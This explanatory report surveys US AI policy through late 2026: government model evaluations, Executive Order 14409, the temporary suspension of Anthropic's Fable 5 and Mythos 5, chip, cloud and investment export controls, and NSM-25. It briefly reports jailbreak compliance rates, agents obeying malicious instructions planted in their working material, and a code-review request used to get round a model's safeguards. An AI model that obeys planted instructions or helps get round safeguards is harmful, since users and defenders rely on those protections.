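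Lutnick also gave the center the new tasks of comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries, looking for hidden malicious behavior in foreign models, and opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. Oduro criticized the center's narrower focus on national security and competition, and its role as the industry's main contact, as a move away from working with universities and civil society groups. However, her account of the 2023 workshop suggests this move began under Biden.

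The center's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, followed the new priorities by comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

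Those are large differences, and security matters to any company choosing a model. The center did not need DeepSeek's consent to test its models, because anyone can download the weights. But the center depends on American developers for access to their unreleased models, which may make it more cautious about publishing what it finds.

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The testing program had grown considerably since the two reports of 2024, though only a small part of its work was public.

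### Executive Order 14409

By then, one model had changed the administration's view of the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to about 50 organizations. The same ability can help defenders fix flaws or let attackers exploit them first. OpenAI announced its own specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Officials disagreed about how much to ask of developers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled a draft order on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competing with China. The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, reduced the period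 to 30 days.

Much of the order concerns the defense of government computers. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The part about models is section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

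1. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether they pass the threshold.
3. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

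The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. The order sets no waiting period between the two releases, and it does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious problem during the 30 days.

Trump's threshold is based on what a model can do, while Biden's was based on training compute. Capability is a closer measure of the danger, and a threshold based on it would cover a small but skilled model. However, a company cannot determine for itself whether the rule applies and has to ask the government. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

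The order also moved control of the process away from the Commerce Department's testers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design it, while NIST had only a consulting role and CAISI was not mentioned. Biden had recognized the NSA's expertise in hacking in his 2024 memorandum, but the agency now also had the power to decide which models deserve special treatment, which the AI Safety Institute had never had.

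Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Participation is voluntary, and Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not mention any consequences for companies that decline.

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the process could miss a dangerous model: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short. It also noted that the order provides no new money. Another law firm's analysis, published by Mondaq, pointed out that there are no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters to the companies left out because early access to a model that can find flaws in everyone's software is valuable.

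### A framework that nobody can read

An official confirmed on August 3, 2026 that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not released it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

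The government has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. This does not justify keeping the rules secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government can reasonably review such models before release. She compares them to encryption products, for which the government published the key lengths that brought a product under export controls but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the AI abilities that trigger a review.

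The comparison is helpful but imperfect because hacking ability, unlike key length, is not a single number that anyone can check. A public description of the threshold would have to be rougher, such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help". Developers would still know more than if the threshold were entirely secret.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already do classified work for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. The checks would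 add time to a process that allows only 30 days, but they would give someone outside the NSA a chance to notice mistakes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and well before the voluntary framework was ready, the government used a compulsory power against a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public in early June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but with stronger safeguards. When users asked Fable 5 about subjects such as hacking or biology, Anthropic's system passed the question to a less capable model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

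Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon, one of the government's trusted partners, had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without permission. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

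The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service mentioned the suspension in its July report and suggested that Congress consider how such actions might affect companies' willingness to comply with a voluntary policy.

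Anthropic disputed the reason for the ban in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable. It argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

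If the facts are as Anthropic described them, the ban did little to reduce marginal risk, because an attacker could use another model. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government never published its evidence. The request also shows why safeguards against hacking are so difficult to build, since a programmer who wants to repair code and a thief who wants to break into it may both begin by asking a model to find the flaws.

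The two sides also disagreed about what led to the controls. An anonymous White House official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied, in effect, that it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch and had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have cooperated before the launch and still resisted withdrawing the product afterwards.

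The government allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. The government negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not tell what it would require of them.

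### Is this licensing?

The suspension quickly affected OpenAI as well. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it publicly as planned. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of access process "should become the long-term default".

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration now runs a licensing system. Officials set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it early, and in OpenAI's case approved the public release date. No law requires developers to wait for approval, but they all saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner also fears that a president could use this power to reward friends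 and punish critics, and he notes that the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when Commerce imposed the controls.

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Section 3 rules out using the order to create a license. Defenders can add that the government suspended one company's models for less than three weeks over a specific security concern. A licensing system would require approval for every covered model. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

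Conner calls the suspension a "stark contradiction" of the order, but that overstates the legal conflict. The ban on licensing applies only to section 3 of the order and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export control law, which the department used against Anthropic. This makes the ban much less reassuring to companies, because a developer can decline the voluntary review, release its model, and receive a letter like Anthropic's the same evening.

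So far, the system has had the effect of a license in two cases, which is too few to show a permanent practice. It also lacks features that make ordinary licensing bearable for companies, where applicants can usually read the requirements, expect a decision by some date and appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Conner similarly wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. They therefore disagree with the administration less about whether the government should ever stop a release than about who should write the rules.

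### CAISSI in late 2026

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and the Commerce Department's center took its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October he set up Jay Clayton's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

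The testing center has not grown along with the AI field. A November 2026 Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, found that it still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff and has no permanent leader. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center.

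Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, which takes much longer than marking answers to a set of questions.

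The center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, questioned what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own auditors, as the signers of the September accord promised to do. Government testers may still have a role because the companies don't pay them and they can work with classified information that a private auditor may not be allowed to see. But these advantages help the public only if the center has enough staff to do the tests and reports its findings outside the executive branch.

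Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Since the center no longer publishes its evaluations, outsiders are unlikely to notice if officials change one.

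## Export controls, cloud reporting and investment rules

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 under export control law. According to GAO (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of technology and certain high-risk activities by Americans, mostly through Commerce. Companies must follow these rules or risk fines or prison, whereas they can decline government testing. Commerce's AI controls began with chips in 2022. The Biden administration then took steps on cloud computing and investment in China, and in its last week it tried to control exports of AI models.

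### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a rule that required a license to send the most advanced computing chips to China, starting October 21. BIS would normally refuse applications. It gave mainly military reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens.

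These reasons all concern particular uses, but BIS could not easily tell how a Chinese buyer would use a chip. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between its civilian and defense industries. BIS therefore controlled the chips by their performance, regardless of the buyer.

The 2022 rule covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell it to China without a license. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

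BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test (National Law Review, 2023). It kept the limit of 4,800 for what it now called total processing performance (TPP). It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) was at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from avoiding the license requirement by splitting an A100 into two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each, because each half would still have a density of about 6.

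Somewhat weaker data-center chips could go to China if the seller notified BIS 25 days ahead and BIS did not object. Gaming chips and others not meant for data centers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. BIS also extended the license requirement to about 40 countries, mostly to stop resale to China. It applied the requirement to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, after press reports had shown Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

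The stated reasons for the controls changed too. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS worried about chips that could train "frontier AI models" for uses such as unmanned combat systems, target recognition and cyberattacks. It also mentioned "large dual-use AI foundation models", five days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made a similar phrase a legal category. Models had become the main concern, but BIS still measured only chips. This meant that it did not have to define a dangerous model, and that it also blocked chips for harmless ones.

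One commenter told BIS that China's military relied mainly on older Chinese chips, which the controls would barely affect. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons needed advanced chips.

The chip controls are still in force, though President Trump has loosened them for some sales. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

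### The cloud proposal of January 2024

A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one through "infrastructure as a service", in which cloud providers let customers run their own software on the providers' computers. In sections 4.2(c) and (d) of Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules on American providers' foreign customers, and BIS published its proposal on January 29, 2024.

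According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), providers and their foreign resellers would have had two main duties, verifying the identity of their foreign customers and reporting transactions that could result in a foreigner training a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The cloud provider would have made these reports, whereas the order placed a separate duty directly on American developers.

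Biden's order set the interim threshold for these reports at more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that also exceeded the order's threshold for clusters. The proposal left the final technical limits to the Commerce secretary, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The proposal would also have let the secretary exempt some providers or restrict customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

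Biden based the rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In a letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he tied them to an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. This law suited rules on foreign cloud customers better than the Defense Production Act suited rules on American developers.

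Commerce did not finalize the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists as proposed. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on large models. But the cyber emergency continued, and a March 2025 Federal Register notice still lists the January 2021 order that first called for identity checks on cloud customers. Commerce could probably still require those checks without new instructions from the president.

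### The July 2024 report on open-weight models

Controls on chips and cloud services do not restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Biden asked for advice on such "open-weight" models in Executive Order 14110, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published its report on July 30, 2024. A week earlier, Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.

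The NTIA looked at dual-use foundation models, as the order defined them, whose developers had made the weights widely available. Publishing weights lets researchers examine a model, helps small companies compete, and lets a hospital, for example, run one without sending patient records to anyone else. But the developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it, and users can train away its safeguards.

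The NTIA judged these dangers by marginal risk, comparing open weights with closed models and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and too little to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government

1. collect evidence about the risks and benefits,
2. compare that evidence with thresholds that would justify action,
3. act if a model passes them, for example by restricting access to its weights.

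The NTIA did not set those thresholds, and its advice was not binding. Its approach was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on the government noticing a dangerous model before the developer published it. The approach offers little protection if officials first test a model after release, as the Commerce Department's testing center did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, and no federal rule restricts their publication.

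### The October 2024 investment rule

American investors can also help Chinese AI companies by providing money, contacts and management advice. In August 2023, Biden again used emergency economic powers to order limits on such investment (Executive Order 14105). The Treasury issued the final rule on October 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025.

The Treasury's rule applies to American people and companies, including foreign companies they control, when they buy shares in certain Chinese companies, form joint ventures with them or start new ones. Besides AI, it covers advanced chips and quantum technology. An investor must check what the Chinese company makes, and for AI the answer depends on both use and training compute:

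| | Investment banned | Investor must notify the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI system | Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed so that it can serve those purposes among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |

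A Chinese company needs to meet only one of the tests in a column. A small model for steering a robot is covered whatever its training compute, and a large chatbot is covered even if its maker has no military customers. The Treasury combined use tests with compute thresholds because each covers cases the other misses. Its compute threshold for a ban is a tenth of the one in Executive Order 14110, and its threshold for notification is low enough to include a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3. The well-known weaknesses of compute thresholds matter less here, since a company can still fall under the use tests.

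The rule exempts publicly traded shares, many small stakes in investment funds, buyouts of Chinese owners, and deals that were binding before January 2, 2025. Investors must send notifications within 30 days of completing a deal. Congress wrote a similar program into the annual defense law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. The 2024 rule applies until the Treasury replaces it.

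### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule under the Export Control Reform Act. It was the only one of these measures that controlled exports of models. The rule required licenses for advanced chips sent almost anywhere in the world, with few limits for 18 close allies and quotas for most other countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

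Chip controls cannot protect an American lead in AI if someone abroad can obtain a finished model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. BIS also required licenses to export the weights of some models. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could generally receive controlled weights without a license, and BIS planned to refuse most other applicants. It also claimed control over weights that companies trained abroad on American chips. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open one. The license requirement did not protect weights from theft by spies, a problem Biden addressed separately in his October 2024 National Security Memorandum.

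The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before the deadline, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No publicly known model exceeded the weight threshold when BIS wrote the rule.

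In the meantime, the administration issued guidance under which a seller may need a license for chips going to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). This use-based rule was much narrower than the one it replaced, and a seller rarely knows what its customers' customers are training.

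Replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. Commerce drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In May, Commerce had to clarify in guidance that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026.

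### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document that introduced its rule on remote access to chips. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to the total provided to all such customers, and data centers that work together as a single system count as one.

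The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data center starts using its chips for restricted customers, the operator needs authorization even though nothing is being shipped. Sellers are expected to keep records of the data center's checks on who owns its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead.

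The main exemption covers data centers that provide computing only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products or videos, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. BIS separately began requiring licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

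The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it had that power. The bill has not passed. Under a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that lawmakers were trying to add it and other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The public can comment on the BIS rule until January 19, 2027.

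### A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai wants to train a model on 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days. Running at 35% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 31.6 million. The company could buy the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary or rent them from a Malaysian data center company. It might also sell shares to an American venture fund to pay for the project.

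| | Buying the chips | Renting the chips | Selling shares to an American fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | License required | Usually no license | No rule in force |
| Early 2025 | License required | Usually no license | Fund must notify the Treasury |
| December 2026 | License required | License required | Fund must notify the Treasury |

In late 2023, the Malaysian data center could import H100s without a license because Malaysia was not one of the roughly 40 countries on the list. Renting the chips to the Shanghai company then counted as a service, which BIS said it did not control. BIS now says its 2023 rule already applied if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Under that interpretation, the same rental would have needed a license in a data center with 3,000 chips but not in one with 10,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule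 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable.

The cloud proposal would not have helped even if Commerce had finalized it, because the provider in this example is Malaysian and the training run is far below 10^26 operations. An American provider would have had to verify the customer's identity, but not report the run.

The Diffusion Rule might have made the rental harder in 2025. It exempted small orders of up to about 27 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, so a new order for 2,000 would have needed approval. But the Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. The finished model would have been about 18 times below the threshold for the rule's control on weights, and the company could have avoided that control even for a larger model by publishing the weights.

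Today the data center's operator needs a license, because 31.6 million TPP is well over the threshold. If it was already serving the Shanghai company when the rule took effect, it has until February 17, 2027 to get one or face future export restrictions. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The company could still rent 750 H100s in a data center with no other restricted customers, but the same training run would take about 240 days instead of 90. It could also rent chips in several unconnected data centers, which would work well for separate experiments but be of little use for one large training run. At this scale, the rule mostly delays training. It covers only chips abroad, so it does not stop the company from renting computers in Virginia. The unfinished cloud proposal would at least have required the American provider to check who the customer was.

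The remote-access rule depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, not on the model's size or abilities. BIS has returned to controlling hardware after briefly trying to control models, but it now also controls who may use that hardware remotely. Of these measures, only the Treasury's investment rule still has a threshold for the model itself.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

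Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that the controls matter. In a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model trailed the leading closed models in world knowledge because it had used less training compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. Developers may blame a shortage of chips for other weaknesses, but they have little reason to make American policy look effective.

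Consistent with these accounts, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese chip production was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than four times that number, but none had shipped.

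Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia stood to gain from ending the controls, but BIS acknowledged in 2023 that they might help Chinese suppliers. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular chatbot ranking had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

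In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a strong model, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. V3 showed that good methods can make up for some missing hardware. It is better evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole than that strict chip controls cannot work, though opponents of the controls often cite it.

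Chip smuggling and rentals also make the results hard to interpret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On November 23, 2026, Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and to six other Southeast Asian companies. The same month, the Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. This suggests that rented chips had been replacing much of what the export controls blocked.

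The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months without stopping them from building strong models. The exact delay is impossible to determine because American labs also had a head start and more money, and would probably have led for a while without any controls. None of these figures measures the military uses that BIS gave as its reason for the controls in 2022. China's military could have enough computing power for radar or missile design even if Chinese companies trailed in chatbots.

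## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, to try to get American soldiers and intelligence analysts to use AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that day that the United States could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". Biden also used the memorandum to help American AI companies find engineers and electricity, and to defend them against foreign spies.

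### Origins and central claim

OMB memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for AI in government, did not cover national security systems. In section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, Biden had given his advisers 270 days to send him a draft of a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. He signed the final text about three months after that deadline, 88 days before he left office.

The public text runs to nearly 40 pages. Officials told CSIS that early American strategy documents on nuclear weapons and space had inspired the memorandum. One such document, NSC-68 of 1950, recommended a massive arms buildup against the Soviet Union. CSIS calls the comparison imperfect because Biden did not propose a buildup. Another difference is that the government ran the nuclear program itself, whereas private companies lead in AI.

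In section 1 of the memorandum, the Biden administration described a "paradigm shift" in AI that had happened "mostly outside of Government". The new systems, especially large language models, depend on enormous amounts of computing power and on expertise concentrated in private companies. The administration expected them to become more powerful and more general as algorithms, chips, investment and training data kept improving. In the Center for a New American Security's expert commentary *Noteworthy* (2024), Michael Depp points out that the government had funded or guided the memorandum's own examples of past successes, such as radar and GPS, whereas with AI it is mainly a customer.

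Biden concluded that many government functions now served by "individual bespoke tools" might be better served by systems that rely, at least in part, on a shared, multi-purpose AI capability. An intelligence agency might have separate programs to translate intercepted messages, pick out names and summarize reports, each built by a different contractor and needing its own training data, security approval and maintenance. A single language model could do all three jobs, and other agencies could use it too. But a flaw in the shared model could affect every job and every agency at once.

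In this part of the memorandum, Biden wrote that shared systems "may" do better than bespoke tools, and he did not tell any agency to retire a tool. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) overstates his position by describing it as a call to end bespoke tools.

### What counts as a frontier AI model

NSM-25 defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. The evidence can come from widely accepted public benchmarks or from similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. Executive Order 14110 had defined a dual-use foundation model by its training, its size and the danger it posed. The memorandum's definition mentions none of these, so a model can meet one definition without meeting the other:

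| Hypothetical model | Dual-use foundation model? | Frontier AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model from several years ago that can help build weapons but trails far behind new models | Yes | No |
| A model with 8 billion parameters that matches the leaders on public tests | No, it is too small | Yes |
| A huge new model that leads the tests but shows no dangerous abilities | No | Yes |
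| A model trained only on protein sequences that can help design a toxin | No, it is too specialized | No |

NSM-25 defines frontier models relative to the field, so a model can lose the label when better ones come out. This suits a document about getting the best models into government, but it would be a poor basis for a safety law, since an old model is no less dangerous once a newer one overtakes it. The definition is also broader than the scope clause in the July 2023 voluntary commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. GPT-4 fell outside that clause but would have met the NSM-25 definition at the time.

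The memorandum did not specify how near the cutting edge a model had to be to count as a frontier model, or who would decide. This vagueness did little harm because the label created no duties for companies. It mainly identified the models that the AI Safety Institute would ask to test. The memorandum also kept the older category of dual-use foundation models for some purposes, such as the guidance the institute was to write on their risks.

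### Tasks and deadlines

The memorandum has three objectives: lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and build international rules for AI. Under each, Biden gave agencies tasks, many with deadlines. Besides the model tests and the rules on risky uses, the main ones were:

| Task | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on buying AI | Defense Department and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | November 23, 2024 |
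| Form a coordination group of chief AI officers | 11 departments and agencies | December 8, 2024 |
| Explore faster visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies | National security adviser | January 22, 2025 |
| Recommend intelligence priorities that cover threats to the AI industry | National Security Council staff and ODNI | January 22, 2025 |
| Write a strategy on international AI norms | State Department | February 21, 2025 |
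| Study joint AI development with allies | Defense Department | March 23, 2025 |
| Analyze the market for AI talent | Council of Economic Advisers | April 22, 2025 |
| List the ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain | ODNI | April 22, 2025 |
| Recommend changes to federal buying rules | Working group on buying AI | May 22, 2025 |

Only the two new groups were due before Biden left office. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted the day after the signing that everything due after January 20, 2025 would depend on the next administration.

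Biden made it a national security priority to bring skilled foreigners in AI and related fields to the United States. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the country's barriers to such immigration its "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition with China. His colleague Constanza Vidal Bustamante expected opposition from both parties because the memorandum had much more on recruiting foreigners than on training Americans. She also noted that it did not specify what "appropriate vetting" of the newcomers would involve.

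The memorandum required the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities. It directed the National Science Foundation to keep sharing computing power with universities and nonprofits through the pilot National AI Research Resource. Biden also asked his chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. Sullivan said AI might require adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts to a grid that CSIS put at about 1,250 gigawatts. Janet Egan of CNAS warned that slow permits were already pushing companies to build in places such as the United Arab Emirates, where energy is cheap.

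A rival who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it. NSM-25 uses the term "critical technical artifact" for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's abilities. Model weights are the clearest example, and some training data and code also qualify. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to these artifacts.

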